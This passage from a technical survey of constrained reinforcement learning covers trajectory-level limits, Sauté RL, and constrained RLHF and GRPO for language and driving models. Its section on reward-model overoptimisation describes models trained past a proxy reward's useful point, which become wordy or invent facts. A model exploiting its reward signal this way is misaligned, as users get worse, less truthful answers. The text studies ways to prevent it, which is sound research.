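The algorithm that Vaswani and colleagues analyse returns a mixture of all the policies it computed, and the strict guarantee applies only to the expected cost of that mixture.

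Two problems with the same limit can also differ greatly in difficulty. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 25, the extra factor is 16 if the safest policy has a cost of 0, but 10,000 if it has a cost of 24. In the second case, an operator could give the robot a safer option, such as stopping at the kerb at zero cost. This would raise the slack from 1 to 25 and reduce the factor to 16, even if the best policy never used that option.

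## Limits on individual trajectories

A limit on J_C restricts only the average cost return over runs. If the delivery robot tosses a biased coin before each run, as described earlier, and drives fast throughout 40% of its runs, its average cost return meets the limit of 4. But each fast run has a cost return of 10, and the rest have a cost return of 0.

The table compares this policy with three others from earlier sections. All four have almost the same expected return and expected cost.

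| Policy | Expected return | Expected cost return | Runs above 4 | Average of the worst 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One choice at the start, always fast with probability 0.4 | 14 | 4 | 40% | 10 |
| Fast with probability 0.4 at every step | 14 | 4 | About half | About 6 |
| Fast for four steps, a fifth with probability 0.855, then slow | 14 | 4 | 85.5% | 4.10 |
| Fast on the first four steps and the seventh, otherwise slow | 13.97 | 3.97 | 0% | 3.97 |

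A limit of 4 on the expected cost return still gives some protection against high-cost runs. Since costs are never negative, by Markov's inequality at most 40% of runs can have a cost return of 10 or more under any policy that meets the limit. The first policy reaches this bound.

Learning algorithms can produce similarly uneven results without a coin toss. Sootla and colleagues trained agents to balance a double pendulum, in a task where lowering the safety cost also lowers performance. CPO and a Lagrangian version of TRPO both met the limit on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Some runs looked like those of an unconstrained agent. The pendulum itself is deterministic, so randomness in the environment does not explain the spread.

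### Stricter ways to write the limit

Let C be the cost return of a single run. A chance constraint limits how often C exceeds d:

P(C > d) ≤ α.

With α at 5%, only the last policy in the table satisfies the chance constraint. A chance constraint does not account for how far a trajectory exceeds the limit, so the third policy ranks below the first, although the third never exceeds it by more than 0.1.

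Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the size into account. It is the average cost return of the worst fraction α of runs, and the constraint requires this average to be at most d. A formula that suits optimisation is

CVaR = min_ν [ ν + E[max(0, C − ν)] / α ].

When α is 1, CVaR is the ordinary expected cost, and as α shrinks, it approaches the highest cost that can occur. For the robot that chooses once, CVaR is 4 at α = 1, 8 at α = 0.5, and 10 at any α up to 0.4. A related constraint limits the expected excess, E[max(0, C − d)], which is 2.4 for the first policy and 0.08 for the third.

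An almost-sure limit requires C ≤ d with probability one. A limit at every step requires each cost c_t to stay below a threshold, also with probability one. The threshold may be constant or change over time, as a speed limit does along a route.

### Which limits imply which

An almost-sure limit of 4 is the strictest of the limits on C. If no run exceeds 4, neither the worst runs nor all runs can average more than 4. A CVaR limit of 4 implies both an expected limit and a chance constraint at the same α. The chance constraint follows because if more than a fraction α of runs exceeded 4, the worst fraction α would all exceed 4, and so would their average.

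A policy can satisfy the chance constraint and still exceed the limit on expected cost return. For example, if the limit is 4 and the chance constraint allows 5% of runs to exceed it, a policy with a cost return of 4 in 95% of runs and 10 in the other 5% satisfies the chance constraint, but its average cost return is 4.3.

Wachi and colleagues prove relations of this kind for the seven formulations in their survey, which do not include CVaR. They call one problem transformable into another if the second can have the same feasible policies. They call the second a conservative approximation of the first if its feasible policies are only some of the first's. For example, a limit on time spent in unsafe states can be transformed into an expected cost limit. If that time is undiscounted, the limit on it is also a conservative approximation of a chance constraint on ever entering those states,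 by the inequality used earlier to bound the chance of any violation.

Their other relations connect limits on a whole run to limits at every step. Start with a remaining budget η_0 = d, and after each step set

η_{t+1} = (η_t − c_t) / γ_c.

The total discounted cost stays within d exactly when every cost c_t is at most the budget η_t available at that step. Requiring the total to stay within d almost surely therefore means limiting the cost at every step, with a threshold that changes over time. A constant threshold could not ration the robot's fast steps, because it would either forbid them all, if it were below 1, or allow them all.

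Wachi and colleagues state a parallel result for expected costs, with the expected remaining budget as the threshold. That threshold depends on the policy, and no fixed list of thresholds could replace it. A fixed list that allowed the robot to drive fast for the first four steps, and also to start driving fast after the ninth, would let it do both, for a combined cost return of 7.3.

They draw no relations between the expected and almost-sure groups and leave the choice to the operator. Almost-sure limits usually give more safety and less reward. In the two-district example, replacing the average limit of 4 with an almost-sure one reduces the extra reward from 12 to 8. They also note in their survey that algorithms for limits on totals usually guarantee safety only after training, whereas those for limits at every step are often designed to be safe during training too.

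### Adding the remaining budget to the state

*Sauté RL*, the method by Sootla and colleagues, turns an almost-sure limit into an ordinary MDP. It has three steps:

1. Add the remaining budget z to the state, starting at z = d.
2. After each action, update it to z′ = (z − c)/γ_c.
3. As soon as z is negative, replace the reward by a penalty of −n per step.

Dividing by γ_c keeps the remaining budget z in units of the current step. In units of the first step, the remaining budget is d minus all discounted costs so far, and a cost at step t reduces it by γ_c^t c_t. In units of step t, the same cost reduces z by c_t, so the update rule is the same at every step. Because costs cannot be negative, z stays below zero once a run exceeds its budget.

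The agent now faces a problem without constraints, and its value function satisfies

V(s,z) = max_a [ r̃(s,z,a) + γ_r Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′,z′) ]

where r̃ is the normal reward if z is at least 0 and −n otherwise. Bellman's principle failed for the expected limit because the risk allowed in district A depended on what the robot would have done in district B. An almost-sure limit applies to each run separately, so the branch that the robot did not take no longer matters. Everything that does matter about the past is in z.

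The safety discount factor γ_c appears only in the budget update, which is part of the transition, so a single Bellman equation works even when γ_c differs from the reward discount factor γ_r.

One simple rule for the delivery robot is to drive fast whenever z is at least 1. Over the first four fast steps, z falls from 4 to 3.33, 2.59, 1.77 and 0.86, so the robot has to slow down. A slow step has zero cost and divides z by 0.9, so z grows to 0.95 and then to 1.06, and the robot drives fast on its seventh step. That leaves a budget of 0.06, which takes 27 slow steps to grow past 1, so the next fast step is the 35th.

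After the seventh step, the robot has secured a return of 13.97, and after the 35th, 13.998. As the run continues, the return approaches 14 and the cost return approaches 4 from below. This matches the best policy under the expected limit, but no run has a cost return above 4. The robot also doesn't need random choices or a step counter, because it uses z to decide when to drive fast.

### Discounting refills the budget

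An almost-sure limit on discounted cost still allows the robot to postpone risk, because slow steps increase the remaining budget. If the robot drives slowly for nine steps and fast from then on, every run stays within the limit of 4.

When γ_c is smaller than γ_r, Sauté RL can also find schedules that no stationary policy in the original state could follow. One example is the best schedule for γ_c = 0.5, which was three slow steps followed by fast driving. These schedules are useful only if the operator intended to discount harm that steeply.

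When γ_c = 1, the budget z never refills. Sootla and colleagues used this value in all their Sauté RL experiments, so they did not test a budget that refills.

### What the experiments measured

In practice, Sauté RL is a wrapper around the environment that tracks the budget and changes the reward, so any standard algorithm can train on it. Sootla and colleagues combined it with PPO, TRPO and SAC, and with two methods that learn a model of the environment. They usually tested policies from five training runs on 100 trajectories each. On a single-pendulum swing-up task, no trajectories under the wrapped versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC exceeded the limit, while some under the Lagrangian versions and CPO did.

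Five hundred trajectories without a violation do not establish safety with probability one. If the trajectories were independent, a violation rate of up to 0.6% is still compatible with them at 95% confidence.

The next table gives their results on Car Goal, where a simulated car drives to a goal near an unsafe region. Higher scores are better. The figures come from data collected during training. The last two columns give the costs that 90% and 99% of runs did not exceed.

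| Algorithm | Task score | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68.02 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64.07 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| TRPO with a CVaR limit | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté TRPO | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

Sauté TRPO scores 0.1 below TRPO-Lagrangian, a small difference next to standard deviations of about 0.45, but their safety costs differ greatly. A minority of high-cost runs accounts for most of TRPO-Lagrangian's average cost, and one run in ten has a cost of 51 or more.

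Sootla and colleagues set the cost budget to the average cost of unconstrained TRPO and give it as 20 for Point Goal, a similar task with a simpler robot. They state no separate budget for Car Goal, but the unconstrained average of 19.88 suggests it is also about 20. TRPO-Lagrangian, CPO and PID-Lagrangian therefore met an expected limit of that size, but unconstrained TRPO already met it too. The table shows how little such a limit controls the spread of costs, but does not show whether these algorithms can enforce it.

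Sauté TRPO also violated the constraint in some runs. If at least 99% of its runs have zero cost and the mean is 0.22, the remaining runs must have an average cost of at least 22, above a budget of 20. Sootla and colleagues also report a few outliers above the limit on the Safety Gym tasks, and a few other runs in which the agent stayed safe but neglected the goal.

The CVaR agent was supposed to keep the average of its worst 1% of runs within the budget, but its 99th percentile was 39, which is over the budget. A sample of 100 runs contains only one run from the worst 1%, so estimates of this tail are noisy and slow to improve.

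Tuning also favoured Sauté TRPO on these tasks, because Sootla and colleagues tuned it but left CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian at their default settings. Their experiment with Reacher, a simulated robot arm, is a better test because they tuned the Lagrangian method instead and the budget of 10 was well below the unconstrained cost of 18.15. Sauté TRPO had a mean cost of 4.51 and a 99th percentile of 9.12. Every other method exceeded the budget at the 99th percentile, including CPO at 13.18 and TRPO-Lagrangian at 14.85. The task scores were almost equal, at −61.35 for Sauté TRPO and −61.15 for TRPO-Lagrangian. However, none of the Lagrangian methods had converged on this task.

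Without z in the state, but with the same penalty, the agent on the double pendulum left much of its budget unused and performed worse, because it could not tell how much remained. Removing z made little difference on the single pendulum, where all test runs started near the same position. The budget followed nearly the same path in every run, so the agent did not need to observe it.

Because d is only the starting value of z, one policy can also work with several limits. Sootla and colleagues trained an agent with limits drawn at random between 5 and 100, then tested it at 40 and 80. It stayed within both limits more reliably than an agent trained only at 60. With such a policy, an operator could tighten the limit without retraining.

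Sauté RL does not prevent violations during training. Sootla and colleagues did not test it with several constraints, and they expect Lagrangian methods to need less data in some cases because those methods use a smaller state.

### What a finite penalty can guarantee

For any finite penalty n, the Bellman equation holds and some optimal policy depends only on s and z. As n grows, the optimal values converge to those of the problem with an infinite penalty. Sootla and colleagues prove that the resulting policy solves the almost-sure problem only for the infinite penalty, but training has to use a finite one.

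The gap appears when a violation is unlikely. Suppose the delivery robot can take a shortcut once, for one extra unit of reward, with a 0.1% chance of an accident that exhausts its budget. After an accident, it receives −n at every later step, a loss of about 9n + 10. With n = 100, the expected loss is 0.91, so the robot takes the shortcut. With n = 200, it refuses this shortcut but would take one with a 0.05% chance of an accident. For any finite penalty, the robot will take the shortcut if the chance of an accident is small enough.

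Very large penalties also cause problems. Sootla and colleagues tried values of n from 0 to 100,000 on the double pendulum with a budget of 40. The 95th percentile of cost stayed just below 40 throughout. The number of outliers above that level fell as n rose to 100 but was higher at 10,000 and 100,000, which they attribute to numerical problems. The average task score peaked at n = 1,000.

An infinite penalty would also rule out every policy if no action were completely safe. Sootla and colleagues kept the hazards in their Safety Gym tasks at fixed positions, instead of placing them at random, so that an almost-surely safe policy could exist.

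In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) also add the accumulated cost to the state, but they use a milder penalty. The penalty is λ times the total cost for a run that exceeds the limit, and zero for a run within it. An ordinary Lagrangian penalizes every run for its cost, including those within the limit.

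For the delivery robot, always driving fast now earns 20 − 10λ, while the best schedule within the limit earns 14, so any λ above 0.6 makes the safe schedule the better choice. With the ordinary Lagrangian, no value of λ singled out a policy that uses the whole limit.

Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough λ enforces a chance constraint. It is sufficient that

λ ≥ (best unconstrained return − best almost-surely safe return) / (αd).

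For the robot with α at 5%, this gives a penalty of 6/0.2 = 30, 50 times what the robot needs. The corresponding bound for the expected limit divides by the gap between d and the largest expected cost that runs within the limit can contribute. The robot can use its budget almost exactly, so this gap is zero and the bound gives no finite penalty.

If the penalty is λ times the excess over d instead of λ times the total, the solution is also optimal for some limit β on the expected excess. The theorem guarantees that β exists and shrinks to zero as λ grows, but the operator cannot choose β directly and must find the matching λ by trial and error, as with fixed penalties. The algorithms start with a high λ and lower it by 5% whenever the worst recent episode stays within the limit.

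*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, the published version of this work, compares the approaches on a small example. Two routes each have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, a third has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3, and the cost limit is 4. The new penalty produces a safe policy once λ reaches 1.1, and the Lagrangian does so once λ reaches 2.6. Both policies earn a reward of 4, while Sauté RL's hard limit earns 3.

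The extra unit of reward is an artefact of the set-up. Jiang and colleagues required the first two methods to take every route at least 10% of the time, but dropped this requirement for the hard limit. Without it, all three methods would take only the third route and earn 3. The best policy under the expected limit takes a risky route in half its runs and the safe one in the other half, earning 5.5. This policy is not the unique optimum under either penalty.

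### A separate multiplier for each state

Another way to prevent an uneven spread of risk is to apply the limit separately to each starting state. Each state then has its own constraint and its own multiplier λ(s), as districts A and B did when each had a separate limit. A single multiplier high enough to enforce the limit in A would discourage fast driving in B entirely.

A continuous state space requires infinitely many multipliers, so a neural network has to estimate them. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual update makes such a network unstable. Raising the multiplier near a hazard also raises it in safe states nearby. When the policy stops visiting a hazardous state, the network can lose the penalty it learned there. Both effects add to the oscillation that a single multiplier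 already shows.

Their method, ALaM, makes two changes. It adds a quadratic penalty, as in the augmented Lagrangian method for a single multiplier, so that the policy reacts to a violation before the multiplier has caught up. It also computes a target for each sampled state,

target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)),

where F(s) measures the expected future violation from s and ρ is the strength of the quadratic penalty. The network then learns to predict these targets by ordinary regression. The older approach nudges the network's weights in the direction of the violation, which can change the multipliers by unintended amounts.

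ALaM combined with SAC had the best overall balance of return and cost among the eight methods compared on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds each. A multiplier network with the usual update oscillated strongly, and replacing only ALaM's regression step with the usual update also made training less stable. The learned multipliers formed a plausible map of risk. As speed increased, the high values around an obstacle spread outwards, in line with the agent's longer braking distance.

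The convergence proof is less persuasive because it assumes that the return is concave and the violation convex in the policy. This assumption fails even for a robot that has to pass two gates in a row. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the usual remedy, working with occupancy measures, is hard to extend to infinitely many constraints.

The experiments also relaxed the strict limit of zero to a tolerance of 0.1, to avoid overly cautious policies. With their discount factor of 0.99, this tolerance allows a run that is certain to have one unsafe step after 230 safe ones. A positive tolerance on F(s) also limits only an expectation, so it controls the average over runs from each state but not every run.

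### How hard the stricter limits are to compute

When the model is known, a linear program finds the best policy under a limit on expected cost. This method does not work for the stricter limits on individual trajectories. With two or more of these, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard, whether or not the policy can randomise. Sauté RL's extra state variable, z, illustrates the difficulty, because its number of possible values can double with each step if every step can have a different cost.

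*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies limits on accumulated cost that must hold at every moment. For non-negative costs, this is the same as an almost-sure limit on the total, but the two differ if the agent can reduce its accumulated cost, for example by recharging a battery. The paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm that allows the accumulated cost to exceed the limit by a small ε. The algorithm rounds accumulated costs down so that it has fewer distinct values to track. Rounding down can admit policies that slightly exceed the limit, but it never excludes one that satisfies it, so the return is at least as high as the best possible under the exact limit.

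McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extends this kind of guarantee to expected, chance and almost-sure limits and to combinations of them. It is the first polynomial-time result for chance constraints, which researchers had studied for more than a decade. The algorithm also puts a budget b into the state, but the agent chooses how to pass it on. Along with an action, it assigns a budget b_s′ to every possible next state. For an expected limit, the assignment must satisfy

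c(s,a) + Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) b_s′ ≤ b.

An almost-sure limit uses the largest b_s′ among the possible next states instead of the average. In the two-district example, ignoring the extra step of discounting, the robot can assign 8 to A and 0 to B under the expected limit, but at most 4 to each under the almost-sure limit. For a chance constraint, the state must also include the accumulated cost, and the agent incurs a cost of 1 if the final total exceeds the limit.

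Choosing the best assignment is as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. McMahan's algorithm processes the next states one at a time and rounds the budget used so far to a multiple of a small unit. With S states and H steps, a unit of ε/(1 + (S + 1)H) keeps the total excess below ε.

An operator who cannot accept any excess can run the algorithm with a limit of d − ε. If this tighter limit is feasible, the resulting policy stays within d and achieves at least as much return as the best policy for the tighter limit. McMahan's earlier algorithm satisfies a single limit exactly but gives up a little return. It also handles almost-sure limits, but not chance constraints.

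The polynomial running time is still far from practical. With A actions and one constraint, the bound on it grows as H⁷S⁶A/ε³. For H = 100 steps and S = 10 states, H⁷S⁶ alone is 10²⁰, and that many operations would take more than 3,000 years at a billion per second. Each further constraint multiplies the bound by H⁶S⁴/ε³. McMahan proves that some growth of this kind is unavoidable, because finding even an approximately feasible policy is NP-hard when the number of constraints grows with the size of the problem.

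## Constrained reinforcement learning for language and robot models

Algorithms that work through every state, like those at the end of the last section, cannot handle a language model. Such a model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. Engineers who want to limit harmful text therefore rely mostly on learned Lagrange multipliers, which need only samples of the model's text.

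### A response as a trajectory

A language model is a policy if the state is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far and the action is the next token. The transition only appends that token to the text. The starting states are the prompts, and a trajectory is one complete response. Because the state contains the whole history, even a stationary policy can use all of it.

Reward and cost usually arrive once, on the last token, because a partial answer is hard to judge. Discounting would then make both depend on the length of the response. With a factor of 0.99, a signal on the last token has a weight of 0.61 in a 50-token response and 0.0066 in a 500-token one. Shorter responses would get more reward, and a long harmful answer would have almost no cost. Both discount factors are therefore usually 1, and the sums stay finite because every response ends. J_C is then the average cost per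 response.

The signals come from checkers or from learned models. A checker is a program that tests something exact, such as whether the answer to an arithmetic problem is right. For qualities that no program can test, the standard approach is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns to give a higher score R to the one they prefer. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that people prefer response y to response y′ at

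1 / (1 + e^(R(y′) − R(y))).

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. Only the difference between scores affects this probability, so the scores would fit the comparisons equally well if 10 were added to every response to a prompt. The shift does not affect an agent that maximises R, but an operator cannot set a meaningful limit on a score whose zero point is arbitrary.

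RLHF usually also penalises the model in proportion to its KL divergence from a reference model, normally the same model before reinforcement learning.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) say *Safe RLHF* was the first work to treat helpfulness and harm as a CMDP. They asked crowdworkers to mark each response as safe or harmful, using 14 categories of harm, and then to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher on helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness. Separating the two questions raised agreement among crowdworkers to 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

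The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings train a cost model. The safe and harmful labels set the cost model's zero point. The training formula compares each labeled response with an imaginary one on the boundary between safe and harmful, which has a cost of exactly 0. It treats harmful responses as more harmful than the imaginary one and safe responses as less harmful, so a positive cost means a response is harmful and a negative cost means it is safe.

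The policy then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below d. Dai and colleagues first set the limit for every response, but relaxed it to an average because the stricter version was hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) again applies the constraint to individual responses, and counts a response as safe only if its cost is at most 0.

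Negative costs weaken an average limit because very safe responses can offset harmful ones, which could not happen with the delivery robot's costs. Dai and colleagues set the limit d to 0 in their first round of training and to −3 in the next two. If safe responses had a cost of −5 and harmful ones a cost of 15, a limit of −3 would still allow 10% of responses to be harmful. The average also covers all prompts, so a model can meet the limit by being very safe on ordinary questions and less safe on dangerous ones, as the robot did with its two districts.

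Dai and colleagues learned λ during training with a version of the usual multiplier update that keeps λ positive. They also assigned half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost, then divided the whole objective by 1 + λ. This gives

(R − λC)/(1 + λ) − (β/2) × KL,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The pull towards the reference model is therefore equally strong at every λ.

Researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. Before the second and third rounds, they attacked the current model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added these to the training data. On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the model's responses after the third round. Human ratings of helpfulness rose by 364 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about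 89% of comparisons against the original model.

Those figures reflect three rounds of new data as well as the constraint. A narrower test compared the first round of Safe RLHF with fixed weights on cost of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged them worse than the learned multiplier. Dai and colleagues tested only seven weights, with none between 2 and 5, so a well-chosen fixed weight might have come closer.

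### Limits on the reward itself

A limit can also protect against errors in the reward model, whose scores track human judgement only up to a point. If training pushes the score past that point, responses get worse, for example by becoming wordy or inventing facts. This is called overoptimisation.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) located that point and used it as a limit in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the line's wording matched the line a person had written, and another measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking or informing. They averaged several other measures of the text's quality and variety as a stand-in for human ratings.

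Maximising either reward alone made the stand-in rating rise and then fall. The reward's score at that peak is called the proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, raising one also moves the other, and the best pair of scores differed from the two separate peaks. The best pair was therefore estimated by fitting a surface to the ratings from all runs and taking its highest point.

Their most successful method changes both the objective and the limits. It keeps the model as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while requiring each reward to equal its proxy point. Because these constraints are equalities, a multiplier can be negative, which penalises the model for raising that reward further. A version that required each reward only to reach its proxy point did almost as well, although the intent score exceeded its target. A third version, which maximised reward as usual but used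 the proxy points as upper limits, did less well. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to instability, since the objective and the limits conflict.

Setting the limits 10% too high or too low reduced the final rating. For a fair comparison, the researchers gave the standard methods ten runs to tune their fixed weights, the same number they had used to find the proxy points. They also developed a version that adjusts the limits within a single run by testing the current model and moving the limits towards better ratings. This version performed well, but few pairs of limits were achievable in this task, so the initial guesses may already have included a good pair.

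All these versions need some access to the true measure of quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeats the procedure with a reward model based on a large language model, using a separate "gold" model as the true measure. It runs the search for the proxy point several times and keeps the most conservative result, which adds a safety margin but reduces the reward somewhat.

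### Successors to Safe RLHF

Several later methods address weaknesses in Safe RLHF that earlier sections described for robots. One is sampling error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and replaces the limit on the plain average with one that must hold with high confidence. According to the summary in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), another method, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average.

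The last policy may also differ from the average over training, and the theory behind Moskovitz and colleagues' updates covers only the average. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) applies to language models the idea of taking a provisional step before each real one. Its constraints are minimum scores on learned reward models.

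Some researchers avoid a learned multiplier during training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes optimising with a fixed penalty. SafeDPO turns the constrained problem into supervised learning on preference data. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* freezes the model's weights and balances reward against cost as the model generates text. An operator could then change that balance without retraining, although the result still depends on the reward and cost signals.

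Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) criticise the multiplier more directly in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*. Their task is to control a hybrid car's engine and battery for 3,605 steps so that the battery ends near a target charge. As with a language model's response, there is no discounting and the constraint depends on the end of the run. They argue that a single multiplier, which responds to the average violation, cannot show which runs violated the constraint. The penalty it multiplies does differ between runs, but the difference can be too weak to guide learning. They therefore add a ranking term that favours compliant runs in each batch over violating ones. Their method sustained feasibility 75.4% of the time, compared with 27.4% for PPO-Lagrangian. It still uses a multiplier, and removing either the multiplier or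 the ranking term made the results worse.

### Normalisation changes what a multiplier does

Rownak and colleagues built their method on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has become a common way to train language models. PPO needs a critic, which can be as large a network as the policy itself. GRPO does without one. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each the advantage

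A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) study how this division interacts with Lagrange multipliers. They use costs of 0 or 1 and make the reward weight λ_R and the multipliers λ_k sum to 1, as Roy and colleagues did for game characters. A cost limit of 0.01 means that at most 1% of responses may violate a requirement.

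The obvious way to add constraints is to combine the signals first,

S = λ_R R − Σ_k λ_k C_k,

and then normalise S within the group. Write Z_R and Z_k for the reward and each cost after subtracting its own group mean and dividing by its own standard deviation, σ_R or σ_k. The deviation of R from its mean is σ_R Z_R, and the same holds for each cost. Dividing the combined signal by its standard deviation σ_S gives

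A = (λ_R σ_R/σ_S) Z_R − Σ_k (λ_k σ_k/σ_S) Z_k.

The effective weight of each standardised signal is therefore λ_kσ_k/σ_S instead of λ_k. A signal that varies little within the group has little influence.

Suppose that the reward and a single constraint both have a weight of 0.5. The reward has a standard deviation of 1, and 5% of the samples violate the constraint, independently of their reward. The cost's standard deviation is √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.218, so

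σ_S = √(0.5² × 1² + 0.5² × 0.218²) ≈ 0.512.

The effective weights are 0.5/0.512 ≈ 0.98 for the reward and 0.5 × 0.218/0.512 ≈ 0.21 for the constraint, so equal multipliers give the reward almost five times the constraint's weight. To give the two equal influence, the constraint's multiplier would have to rise to about 0.82, or to about 0.91 if only 1% of samples violated the constraint.

Raising one multiplier also changes σ_S, which changes the effective weight of the reward and of every other constraint.

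Girgis and colleagues change the order of the two operations. They normalise each signal separately and then combine the results:

A = λ_R Z_R − Σ_k λ_k Z_k.

In the example, both signals now have a weight of 0.5. The paper acknowledges that this does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. In the original units, a violation has a weight of 0.5/0.218 ≈ 2.3 and a unit of reward has a weight of 0.5, so a violation counts 4.6 times as much relative to reward as λ implies. The extra weight grows as violations become rarer.

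Normalising the combined signal instead divides the Lagrangian's gradient within each group by a single number, σ_S, which changes its length but not its direction. But when the algorithm adds up groups with different values of σ_S, the summed gradient can point in a different direction. If every response in a group earns the same reward, only the costs vary. Dividing by σ_S then rescales the cost differences to unit standard deviation, so a single constraint has an effective weight of 1 even if its multiplier is 0.01. Separate normalisation would keep its weight at 0.01.

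The fix makes the multipliers easier to control, but operators can no longer read λ as the reward lost per unit of cost, as they could on the delivery robot's frontier. The limit keeps its meaning because λ still rises or falls with the measured violation rate.

Neither order helps when a group contains no violations, because every response then has the same cost. If 1% of responses are violations and samples are independent, about 92% of groups of eight contain none.

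### Gridworld, driving and arithmetic

Girgis and colleagues first tested the two orders in a 10 × 10 grid where an agent has to reach a goal. The agent may enter lava at most 1% of the time and let its battery run low at most 1% of the time. When they normalised the combined signal, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, although the multipliers were small. With separate normalisation, the rates rose towards the limits and learning was more stable across five seeds. In a related test with fixed weights, a lava weight of 0.01 almost eliminated lava visits under combined normalisation. A likely explanation is that reward varied little within some groups, since the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal.

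The driving test started from a model with 3 billion parameters that plans a car's path from images and text. The constraints required it to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and keep to the correct direction in 99% of scenes. The main reward covered progress, comfort and similar goals. The table shows the results on difficult test scenes. The first four columns are for real scenes, and a constraint score of 0.99 would meet the target.

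| Method | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Correct direction | Progress | Overall, real scenes | Overall, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.978 | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO on the overall score | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.947 | 0.944 | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.994 | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined normalisation | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.987 | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
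| Constrained GRPO, separate normalisation | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.989 | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |

The overall score is zero for any scene with a serious violation. Training on it directly made the model worse, probably because the score is zero no matter which requirement the model failed or how close it came to meeting it. All three methods with learned multipliers improved the score on real scenes.

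Separate normalisation performed better than combined normalisation on both sets of scenes. Under combined normalisation, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but the model missed the target and kept improving on progress. This is the opposite of the gridworld result, where the constraint was too strong. The formula for the effective weights can produce either outcome.

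PPO-Lagrangian, the older method, caused a collision in 1.4% of real scenes, compared with 4.3% for Constrained GRPO with separate normalisation. It also had the higher overall score on synthetic scenes. However, it made less progress along the route and needs a critic. No method met all three targets on the test scenes. A limit that holds on average over the training scenes may not hold on harder ones.

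The last test used grade-school arithmetic problems from the standard GSM8K benchmark. The reward favoured short answers, and the constraints set target rates for correct answers, the right format and whole-number results. Checkers can test these requirements exactly. The table gives the share of correct answers for three sizes of the same language model. GDPO is another recent method that normalises signals separately, but it does not use learned multipliers.

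| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.604 | 0.642 | 0.891 |
| GDPO | 0.629 | 0.770 | 0.768 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined normalisation | 0.640 | 0.751 | 0.731 |
| Constrained GRPO, separate normalisation | 0.712 | 0.802 | 0.887 |

On the largest model, GDPO cut answers to an average of 127 tokens, which reduced accuracy. Constrained GRPO with separate normalisation used 257 tokens and was far more accurate. PPO-Lagrangian used 328 tokens and was marginally more accurate than Constrained GRPO. Constrained GRPO has a clear advantage over PPO-Lagrangian on the two smaller models, but on the largest its advantages are shorter answers and not needing a critic.

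### Robots that train on predicted video

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies separate normalisation to a robot arm whose policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm has to complete tasks without touching obstacles. To avoid real collisions, *SafeDojo* trains the policy inside a world model, a network that predicts the video that a sequence of movements would produce. One learned model scores the predicted frames for success, and another estimates the probability of contact at each step.

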